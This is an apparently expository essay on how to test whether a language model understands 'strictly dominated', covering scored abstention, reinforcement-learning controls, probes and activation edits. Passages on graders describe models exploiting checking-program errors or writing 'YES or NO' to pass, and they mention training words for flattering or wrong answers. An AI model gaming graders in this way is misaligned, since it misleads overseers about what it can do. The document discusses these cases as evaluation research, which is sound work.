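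Stating the probability in some prompts, as Moon did, is also useful. If a model can't decide correctly when told that its answer is 80% likely to be right and that an error loses 9 points, it has a problem with the scoring rule. Its failure to abstain on difficult tables would then be weak evidence about how well it can identify the limits of its grasp of "strictly dominated". Training the model with a reward that includes the penalty might make it follow the rule, as it did to some extent in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, but the tester would then be studying a changed model.

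If the model makes the same decisions at every penalty, even on tables where they should change given its confidence, the penalty affects its score but doesn't act as an incentive. Its errors at a penalty of 9 are then no better evidence that it lacks the concept than its errors at a penalty of 0.

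## Training with reward: does it reveal understanding or create it?

If a model ignores the penalties in its prompt, a tester can instead train it with rewards, a method called *reinforcement learning*, and then test it on new payoff tables. But training changes the model, so the tester ends up testing a somewhat different model from the one they were asking about.

### One training step

Suppose the program gives the model the opening table, where Up yields 4 and 2 and Down yields 3 and 1, and the question "Is Down strictly dominated?" The model currently has a 25% chance of answering YES, 50% of answering NO and 25% of answering "I don't know". The program draws four answers and gets YES, NO, NO and "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, their rewards are 1, −3, −3 and 0.

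The program now compares each answer with the others. In the version that Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use, the *advantage* of answer $i$ among $n$ answers is its reward minus the average reward of the rest:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

YES received a reward of 1 and the other three answers averaged −2, so its advantage is 3. Each NO has an advantage of about −2.33. "I don't know" received 0, but its advantage is about 1.67 because the other three answers averaged about −1.67.

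The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. For simplicity, suppose it changes each reply's logit directly, by a tenth of that reply's total advantage. The chance of YES rises from 25% to 36% and that of "I don't know" from 25% to 31%, while the chance of NO falls from 50% to 33%. A real program changes the model's weights, so the step also affects the model's answers to other tables. If all four answers had been NO, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from this table.

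This step reinforces the smallest-number shortcut as much as the real rule, since both lead to YES here. If the model does well on new tables after thousands of steps, it may have had the concept from the start and only learned to apply it. It may instead have learned the concept from the rewards, or learned something narrower that the grader accepts.

### Compare the learning curve with an invented term's

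A model that already connects "strictly dominated" with the right rule should need less training than one that has to discover the rule from rewards. The tester can measure the head start by training other copies of the model on an invented term, such as "torved" from the earlier example, which requires another strategy to pay at least 3 more against every move. But that rule might be harder to learn than strict dominance. To allow for this, the tester can pair each phrase with each rule and leave all definitions out of the prompts. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

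| Phrase in the question | Rule the grader applies | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| strictly dominated | strict dominance | 40 |
| torved | strict dominance | 200 |
| strictly dominated | at least 3 more | 350 |
| torved | at least 3 more | 240 |

Here the model learns strict dominance five times as fast when the question uses its real name. It also learns the other rule more slowly when the question calls it "strictly dominated", as one would expect if the model already took the phrase to mean something else. Each comparison keeps the rule the same, so neither difference can come from one rule being harder. The experiment needs training tables with the same share of YES answers under both rules, and several runs per pairing, because chance affects how fast a model learns.

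A head start could still come from a loose association between the phrase and comparing payoffs. Training another copy to apply the strict rule under the name "weakly dominated" would show how much of the head start comes from that association.

Learning curves can distinguish between models with the same test score. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two checkpoints of the model OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. The better checkpoint may have had more latent arithmetic ability, or it may have learned arithmetic faster. Comparing two phrases in one model avoids some of this ambiguity, because the same model does the learning both times.

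### Replace the rewards with coin tosses

Another control is to train a copy of the model on the same tables with random rewards, or to shuffle the real rewards among the answers. Mao and colleagues prove that a reward carries no information about which answers are right if it is independent of the question, the answer and everything earlier in training. So if random rewards improve the model on average, the model can't have learned the rule from them.

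Training can sometimes raise a model's accuracy even when the reward doesn't favour correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded particular wrong answers, and 21.4 when they rewarded answers by coin toss. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse with random rewards.

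A change of method may explain part of the improvement. Before training, Qwen wrote its reasoning as Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, it used code in around 90% of its answers or more. But if both accuracies had stayed the same, even using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, so something else must have improved too.

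The gain may be smaller than reported. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that several studies of this kind, including Shao and colleagues', had underestimated the models' scores before training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of Shao and colleagues' paper, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3%, instead of the paper's 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, the random rewards would have added about 6.5 points and the correct ones about 14.

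Researchers also disagree about why random rewards help at all:

- Qwen may have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.
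- The training algorithm may favour habits the model already has. It limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit can strengthen behaviour that was already likely.
- Stronger models may simply suffer less from random rewards, because fewer of the answers that get rewarded by chance are wrong. This is the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which rejects the one based on the limit.

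*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report that random rewards can help on a narrow set of training prompts if the model is already likely to answer correctly, but damage its abilities when the prompts are varied.

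Memorised tests can't be the only explanation, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early in OLMo-2's training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of its main training phase, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on more selective data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though four of the eight runs accounted for most of this. Across twelve checkpoints from that later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. So a model that fails to improve with random rewards may still have the ability being tested.

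It is also unclear what the improvement consists of. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model had practised no arithmetic, so it may only have become better at setting out its work, as the researchers acknowledge. (The 68.5% is also the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run requires the correct answers that the method is supposed to do without. Averages are safer.)

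If random rewards improved a model's answers about strict dominance, the tester could conclude that the model hadn't learned the rule from the grader. To conclude that the model had the concept before training, the tester would also have to rule out trivial reasons for the untrained model's lower score, such as replying in the wrong format. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen's accuracy by 13.8 points just by rewarding it for putting something in the box meant for the final answer.

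### Change the grader and the task

Suppose the grader gives full marks to any reply that contains the correct word. A model could then learn to write "YES or NO" every time and get a perfect score without looking at the payoffs. A second, separately written grader with stricter rules would catch this. New types of task catch other problems. If the model trained only on YES or NO questions, the tester can ask it to write or edit tables, as in the earlier list. A model that learned the definition should do better on most of these tasks than one that learned to look for the smallest number, which will probably fail some of them.

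Failure on the new tasks is harder to interpret, because training on one-word answers can make a model worse at longer ones. The tester should therefore give the untrained model the same tasks for comparison.

Graders can also mark right answers wrong. Terven and colleagues scored factual answers by checking whether they exactly matched a list of accepted ones. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. They hadn't chosen the responses purely at random, so the grader's overall error rate may differ from 27%. But training with such a grader rewards a model for matching the list's wording as well as for knowing the answer.

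Models sometimes pass tasks in ways the tester didn't intend, such as by exploiting an error in the checking program, and the score can depend heavily on how the tester counts these passes. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, passes 30 by exploiting the checking program and fails 20. Its score is 80% if the exploits count as passes, 50% if they count as failures and 71% if the tester leaves them out. None of these figures is clearly the right one, because the model might have solved some of the 30 tasks properly without the exploit. The tester should report the number of exploits and run those tasks again with the error fixed.

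A grader that worked for one model may not work for another. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit an error if it never produces the output that triggers it. In one study it covers, Llama-3.1-8B did not exploit the grader even after researchers primed it to, unlike Qwen models of a similar size.

### Does reward add ability?

The controls would be easier to interpret if researchers knew how often reinforcement learning teaches a model something new. The evidence so far comes from mathematics, code and similar problems with checkable answers, not from the meanings of words.

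Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods mostly make existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after training by a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

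$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, an untrained model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of those problems that the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

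Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. They checked 25 difficult school-level problems that a model without reward training had answered correctly at least once. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for those problems. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve.

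Clay and colleagues agree that a model can't learn from a reward it never receives. In their simplest experiment, they rewarded the model only for producing a particular line from a film in full. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. But they argue that this limit applies only to all-or-nothing rewards, and that a model can learn behaviour it almost never produced if it gets accurate partial credit for coming closer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities, by controlling the order of the problems. Reproducing a line from a film is very different from learning a concept, but these arguments are reason enough not to assume that reward can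 only bring out abilities the model already had.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem twice in 100 attempts before training with reward can produce the solution, but someone relying on its answers can't tell which two are right. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability only if it reliably succeeds when it tries. By that standard, training that raises the success rate from 2% to 90% gives the model a capability, even if it could already produce every step of the reasoning.

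The pass@k comparison doesn't work with YES or NO questions about "strictly dominated", because a model that guesses will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The tester would have to compare the trained and untrained models on tasks that are hard to get right by luck, such as writing a table that meets several conditions.

The two-answer format also removes the obstacle that stopped Qwen3-1.7B. A model that knows nothing about strict dominance will still answer YES to many dominated rows, so it will receive rewards from the first step and could learn the rule from them. Partial credit for each correct comparison of two payoffs makes this even more likely, because the model is then rewarded for each step of the method. Success after such training is therefore weaker evidence of what the model understood beforehand.

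### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Training with a penalised score might at least teach a model to recognise which questions it can't answer. Terven and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. The prompt included a threshold $t$, and the model scored $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These scores are the earlier penalty scale multiplied by $1-t$. They trained the model in four ways, three times each, and tested it at two thresholds not used in training.

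Training made the model much more cautious. Before training, it gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones per 100 questions. After the most successful version of the training, it gave about 21 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Its average score rose from −0.141 to 0.009, barely above the zero it would have earned by abstaining on every question.

The model showed little sign of having learned to follow the threshold. When the penalty for an error during training depended on the threshold in the prompt, raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions the model answered by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points when the training penalty was fixed. The variable penalty gave a better average score, but the difference was too uncertain to show an improvement, and in one of the three runs the fixed penalty scored better.

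The advantage formula suggests one possible reason. On this scale, a right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one. If none of the sampled responses is an abstention, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average reward of the other responses cancels the change. So the model can learn what the threshold means only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on.

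Training a separate program to predict which answers were right worked better. The program decided which of the original model's answers to release, without changing them. It released answers to 30.9% of the questions, with an error rate of 14.5%, while a filter based on the original model's own confidence released answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. On a different set of questions, though, the program still scored slightly below zero.

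### Teaching a new word and asking what it means

Reinforcement learning can change any of the weights that the training program adjusts, so it is hard to tell whether the model had an ability before training. By contrast, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only the word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer.

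The training used examples, not rewards for the model's own answers. Each example had an ordinary question, a request for an answer of the new kind, and two responses, only one of which had the intended quality. The qualities included being one sentence long, flattering the user and being wrong. Across seven such qualities, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its usual level to the level in the training examples. Because the rest of the model had not changed, it must already have been able to write in most of these ways, and the new words gave people a way to ask for them.

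Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new words meant. For the word that produced wrong answers, one reply described responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although no training example included a description. To check such definitions, the researchers put them into the original prompt in place of the new word. Definitions that another model compiled from a series of these replies had 83% of the full effect on average, against 92% for the words themselves. Single-word synonyms did much worse, with an average of 25% for the model's most common suggestion.

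When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word that produced one-sentence answers, the list included "lack", a stranger suggestion that seemed to be a mistake but did shorten answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a "machine-only synonym" because it reliably produces short answers, although no person uses it to mean "short".

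Any odd word in that position might shorten the answers, but "record", another suggested synonym, had no effect. A person given the same request might also guess that the answer should leave something out, so the request would be worth testing on people. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge meaning by effects alone. "Lack" passed the substitution test although it isn't an acceptable definition, and "detailed", a reasonable synonym for the word that produced long answers, did not make them longer.

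The same method could help with strict dominance. A tester could train the embedding of a new word on correctly labelled tables, ask the model to define the word, and give the definition and some new tables to a copy of the model that hadn't had this training. If the definition mentioned the smallest number, or the copy made mistakes on tables where neither row dominates, the embedding had probably learned the shortcut. An invented word is better than "strictly dominated" because the model could recite the textbook definition of the real term whatever rule it had learned.

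Nobody seems to have tried this with an exact concept of this kind, and the qualities that Hewitt and colleagues taught are mostly stylistic. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the same work, acknowledges that researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned. So the model might have learned the right rule even if it couldn't define the new word.

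## Looking inside the model: probes and interventions

A model's labels, abstentions and definitions are all text it produces. A tester with access to the weights can also check whether the activations distinguish dominated strategies from others, and whether that distinction affects the answers.

### Building a probe for "strictly dominated"

The tester starts with payoff tables and their correct labels, which the checking program supplies. Suppose there are 4,000 two-by-two tables, and Down is strictly dominated in half of them. For each table, the tester runs the model on a prompt that asks whether Down is strictly dominated, and records one layer's activation at the prompt's last token. This activation, $h$, is a list of numbers, often several thousand long.

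The tester then fits a *logistic regression*, a simple classifier that gives each number in the list its own weight and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{Down is strictly dominated} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad w \cdot h = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

A fitting program chooses the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels of 3,000 tables as probable as possible, without changing the model's own weights. The probe predicts "dominated" when the score $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain this geometrically in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Each activation is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the fitting program searches for a flat boundary with the dominated cases on one side and the rest on the other. The list $w$ gives the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

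The probe's accuracy is the share of the remaining 1,000 tables that it labels correctly. An accuracy of 96% would mean that a weighted sum of one layer's activations can separate the two cases in 96% of tables like these. The probe's accuracy doesn't measure how often the model understands the term or gives correct answers itself.

The choice of examples affects what the probe learns. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe for "politician" may detect anything political, or any person, if the contrasting examples are badly chosen. Similarly, a probe for "strictly dominated" may just compare totals if Down has the higher total in every table where it isn't dominated. The near misses from the behavioural test are therefore useful here too.

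At the last token the model is about to answer, so a probe trained on that activation may detect that YES is the likely next word, which would add little to the behavioural test. To prevent this, the tester can ask in half of the prompts whether Down is *not* strictly dominated. The label still records whether Down is dominated, but in those prompts the correct answer is NO when it is.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

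The prompt contains the payoffs, so the activations almost certainly encode them in some form. A flexible enough probe could extract the four numbers and compare them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if the activations preserve the whole input, an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

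A probe that only computes a weighted sum is less able to do this. Suppose the activations were the four payoffs. Down pays 3 against both moves, and Up pays 2 and 6 in one table, 6 and 2 in another, and 4 and 4 in a third. Down is strictly dominated only in the third table. That table's payoffs are the average of the other two tables' payoffs, so its score must be the average of their scores, and the probe can't give the first two tables negative scores and the third a positive one. If a linear probe classifies all such tables correctly, the model must have done some of the combining of payoffs itself. But real activations represent numbers in more complicated ways, so even a linear probe needs a control.

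Hewitt and Liang's control is to give the probe a task with random labels. They had trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

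$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probe with a hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, memorised random labels almost as well as it identified real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first). Its accuracy on the first layer may have been higher simply because that layer made it easier to tell words apart.

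This control needs adapting for payoff tables. If every table had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new tables, so control accuracy would be about 50% and selectivity would not measure how much the probe could memorise. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs across tables. For example, the tester could randomly assign YES or NO to each number from 0 to 99, then give each table the label assigned to its payoff for Down against Left.

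Low selectivity doesn't prove that the activations lack the property. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, it leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations that identify each word clearly also make random labels for words easier to learn. The paper's own kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

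More recent controls test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than probes trained on the shuffled labels. Someone studying strict dominance could similarly shuffle labels among tables whose smallest number is in Down's row. Down is dominated in only some of these tables, so a probe that does better on them than one trained on the shuffled labels must be using something besides the smallest number.

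Another method is to train a second probe on a false version of the rules. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard at MIT trained a small language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, and used a probe to recover the robot's movements from the activations. According to MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, they then trained a new probe on flipped meanings, so that "up" meant "down". If the original probe had worked out the movements from the instructions, the new one should have done equally well. It made more errors, which suggests that the activations contained the original movements.

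Exchanging "higher" and "lower" would be a poor control for payoff tables, because Down would then count as dominated whenever it really dominates Up, and the model may represent that too. A better false rule works across columns, comparing Up's payoff against Left with Down's against Right, and Up's against Right with Down's against Left. This takes as many comparisons as the true rule, but there is little reason to expect a model to make them all. In the opening example, Down counts as undominated under this false rule because its 3 is higher than Up's 2. The false rule agrees with strict dominance on five out of six random tables with four different payoffs, so the tester should compare the two probes on the tables where the rules disagree.

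### Baselines and new kinds of table

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a baseline that doesn't use the model at all. The *floor* is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, such as which words it contains. The *ceiling* is the accuracy that the full input allows. A probe's normalised score is then

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

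On a set of tables where half are dominated, the smallest-number shortcut is right about every dominated table and two thirds of the others, so its accuracy is about 83%. A score of 100% is possible because the payoffs determine the answer. A probe with 90% accuracy therefore closes only 40% of the gap between the shortcut and a perfect score. This result depends on which description sets the floor. A description that included both column comparisons would reach 100%, and the probe could not improve on it, so the tester should choose the description before seeing the probe's results.

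Garg's reanalysis of well-known experiments, in which probes identified true statements from a model's activations, shows how much the floor can affect the strength of the evidence. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, word patterns alone gave 97% to 99% accuracy, so the probes' success on those statements was weak evidence that the model represented truth. But when Garg trained a text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance. The published probes still reached 97% on the same transfer.

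A tester can apply the same check to strict dominance by training the probe on two-by-two tables and testing it on tables with three rows, or on games described in a story. A probe that relied on the layout of the original tables should do badly. But a probe could also do badly on stories because the model represents dominance differently there. Training a separate probe on stories would help to distinguish these explanations.

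### Changing the activation

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe detects. Testing that requires a causal intervention. According to MIT News, Rinard acknowledged that the robot experiments were not designed to settle the question.

One intervention erases the distinction. With $h$, $w$ and $b$ as before, the tester replaces the activation with

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_i w_i^2.$$

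This moves every activation onto the probe's boundary, where the probe scores every case zero and can no longer separate them. If the model relied on this distinction, its answers about dominance should get worse. The tester should also train a new probe on the edited activations, because the same information may remain in another direction.

Alternatively, the tester can push the activation towards the opposite label by adding a multiple of $w$:

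$$h' = h + \gamma w.$$

A negative $\gamma$ pushes towards "not dominated". If the model had answered YES about the opening table, it should now answer NO. This change alone isn't enough, because $w$ might just be a direction that makes the model say YES. Other questions about the same table separate the two possibilities:

| Question about the opening table | Answer before | Prediction if $w$ carries dominance | Prediction if $w$ carries "say YES" |
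|---|---|---|---|
| Is Down strictly dominated? | YES | NO | NO |
| Is Down a best reply to either of the opponent's moves? | NO | YES | NO |
| Does Down pay 3 against Left? | YES | YES | NO |

With two rows, Down is a best reply to some move exactly when it isn't strictly dominated, so the answers to the first two questions should change together. The payoffs haven't changed, so the answer to the third should stay the same. The experiment on confidence and abstention in Gemma 3 27B lacked a check of this kind, so a general tendency to abstain could explain part of its result.

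The tester should also shift activations by the same amount in random directions, since a large enough change can disrupt almost any answer. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the payoffs are still in the prompt, and later layers may compare them again.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from earlier moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a view of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that probes could still recover the contents of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that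 were legal on the edited board.

Li's probes were nonlinear, and van Duijn and colleagues worry that the probes, rather than the model, may have computed the board. Linear probes had failed when squares were labelled black, white or empty. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then recovered the board almost perfectly, and edits along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves as expected. The earlier linear probes had failed because the model represented the board from the point of view of the next player.

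Garg's baseline, a classifier that used who had placed each disc but not any later colour changes, supports this interpretation. It got 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for the linear black-and-white probe. With the relabelled discs, the baseline got 81% and the linear probe 99%. The model's activations must therefore have tracked the colour changes, which are not recorded in the list of moves.

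*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) compares the model's predictions after an edit with the full set of legal moves on the edited board, which is a stricter test than checking whether one answer changes. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models that had learned more than one version of the game's rules. Probes trained under one set of rules could edit boards under another almost as well as the probes trained for them, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. So probes for "strictly dominated" in English and in German may pick out a state that has the same function in both languages, even if they point in different directions. To find out, the tester would have to use each probe to edit the model's internal state on prompts in the other language.

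*MetaOthello* made its edits at every layer, though it notes that this may be more than necessary. If only some layers were edited, the model might restore the original board from the list of moves, which is still in its input.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its representation of the board and then using that representation to predict legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz cite preliminary work in which the model seemed to rely on many local rules for these steps rather than a few general ones. For example, one rule seemed to apply only after a move to a particular square with particular neighbours.

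Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether Othello-GPT's activations encode the rules of the game as well as the state of the board. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish moves to an occupied square, moves that trapped no discs and moves out of turn. A simpler detector used only the distance between activations on consecutive turns, with no labelled examples of illegal moves. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers did not test whether changing these activations would make the model break a rule, so the evidence that the model uses the encoded information is still stronger for the board than for the rules.

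Cao and colleagues also warn that a model can represent the board accurately and still depend on memorised patterns. They cite a version of Othello-GPT that was trained on championship games. When researchers replaced a few of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

### From information to understanding

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

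For strict dominance, a probe with good controls can establish that the activations carry the information, and erasing the distinction from them tests whether the model uses it. The activations might also misrepresent the distinction, which would explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. A model that answers NO about the opening table may likewise have represented Down as undominated, with the later layers working as usual. If so, correcting the activation should change the answer to YES. If it doesn't, the mistake probably comes from somewhere else, such as the step from the representation to an answer.

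*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition about error, arguing that calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. That may be right for a general theory, but a tester still has reason to keep the condition because it helps predict which errors a correction should repair.

Even a state that meets all three conditions may fall short of understanding a word. A model could represent that Down is dominated in one kind of table but be unable to connect this fact with anything else. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding and think language models reach them to some extent.

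*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways something can appear. The example cited is a feature, or direction in the activations, that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions. The equivalent for strict dominance would be one feature that responds to the phrase, its definition, a German translation and tables that show it.

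*State-of-the-world understanding* involves representing facts and updating them, as Othello-GPT does with the board. A model with this kind of understanding of payoff tables would represent Down as dominated in the opening table, and would update that representation if the prompt later raised Down's payoff against Right from 1 to 2.

*Principled understanding* requires a general procedure that replaces memorised cases. The main example is a small model that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to convert the numbers into angles and add them as rotations around a circle. To show principled understanding of strict dominance, researchers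 would have to find a mechanism that compares payoffs column by column, whatever the numbers are.

Large models often combine several partial methods. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92 while others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. Some philosophers think that understanding requires a few simple principles, but Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need such principles because their memory is limited, and that a model has no such need. Their reply is persuasive if the partial methods give the right answer across the term's whole range of uses. Because a model may combine methods, a tester who finds one sensible mechanism can't assume that it controls every answer.

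Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a subject in this sense if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the subject, is connected to the subject by stable principles, and supports reliable predictions. The internal model must also describe the regularities more briefly than a list of cases would, so the 12.5-megabyte file of answers to every two-by-two table would not count. Understanding comes in degrees on this account, and Freeborn thinks neural networks often have a "fractured" kind, with parts that work locally but are only weakly unified.

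He leaves language models for separate treatment because he thinks people often confuse two questions about them: whether a model understands language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world. The same distinction applies to "strictly dominated". A probe may show that the activations separate dominated rows from undominated ones in prompts that never mention the phrase. That would be evidence that the model represents the relation, but not that it connects the relation to the term.

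### Representations that the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a way to look for that connection. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at position $t'$, which is the same position or a later one. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

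$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The lens applies $J_\ell$ to an activation and converts the result into logits in the model's usual way, which ranks the words in the model's vocabulary. The averaging is meant to separate words that the model is generally ready to use from those that happen to follow in one prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens also listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts".

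When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. They conclude that models have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples. A tester could show a model payoff tables without mentioning dominance, ask which row to play, and check whether "dominated" ranks higher in the lens when a row is dominated. If it does, the activations link the relation to the word. The researchers were able to swap the representations of two words, so a tester could also replace the representation of "dominated" with that of "dominant" and see whether the model's choice changes.

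The lens works best for words that are a single token, so it might detect "dominated" but not the difference between "strictly dominated" and "weakly dominated". Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. A high rank for "dominated" shows only that the model is disposed to use the word, and whether the word is correct still depends on the table.

### How the two standards compare

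| | Incentivised behavioural test | Probe with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's answers | The model's activations, and the ability to change them |
| Main cost | Writing good items and collecting enough answers | Collecting activations, training control probes and running edited versions |
| Who fixes the correct labels | A program or human judges | The same program or judges |
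| What it can miss | A shortcut that no item exposes, or an ability that the answers don't reveal | Information in a form the probe can't detect, or a mechanism outside the edited layers |

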